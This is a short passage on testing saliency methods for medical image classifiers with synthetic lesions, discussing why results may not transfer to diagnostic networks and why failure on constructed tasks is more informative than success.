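A network trained on synthetic lesions learns to detect those lesions, and possibly small errors in how the software made them. Its internal features may differ from those of a diagnostic network, so a saliency method that explains it correctly could behave differently on the diagnostic network. Testers can avoid retraining by inserting synthetic lesions into images for an existing diagnostic classifier, but then they don't control what the classifier learned to use.

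Arun and colleagues ran weight randomisation tests on eight saliency methods, using the same architecture on two chest radiograph datasets. Five methods failed on one dataset and two failed on the other. Results could vary more between synthetic and real disease than between these two datasets, so there is little reason to expect findings from synthetic images to transfer easily.

Failure on a constructed task is usually more informative than success. If a method highlights one lesion when the tester has confirmed that only the other affects the output, there is little reason to trust it on harder images without further evidence. If the method succeeds, the tester still has to check it on the diagnostic classifier, preferably with lesions of several sizes and contrasts, placed where the disease occurs.
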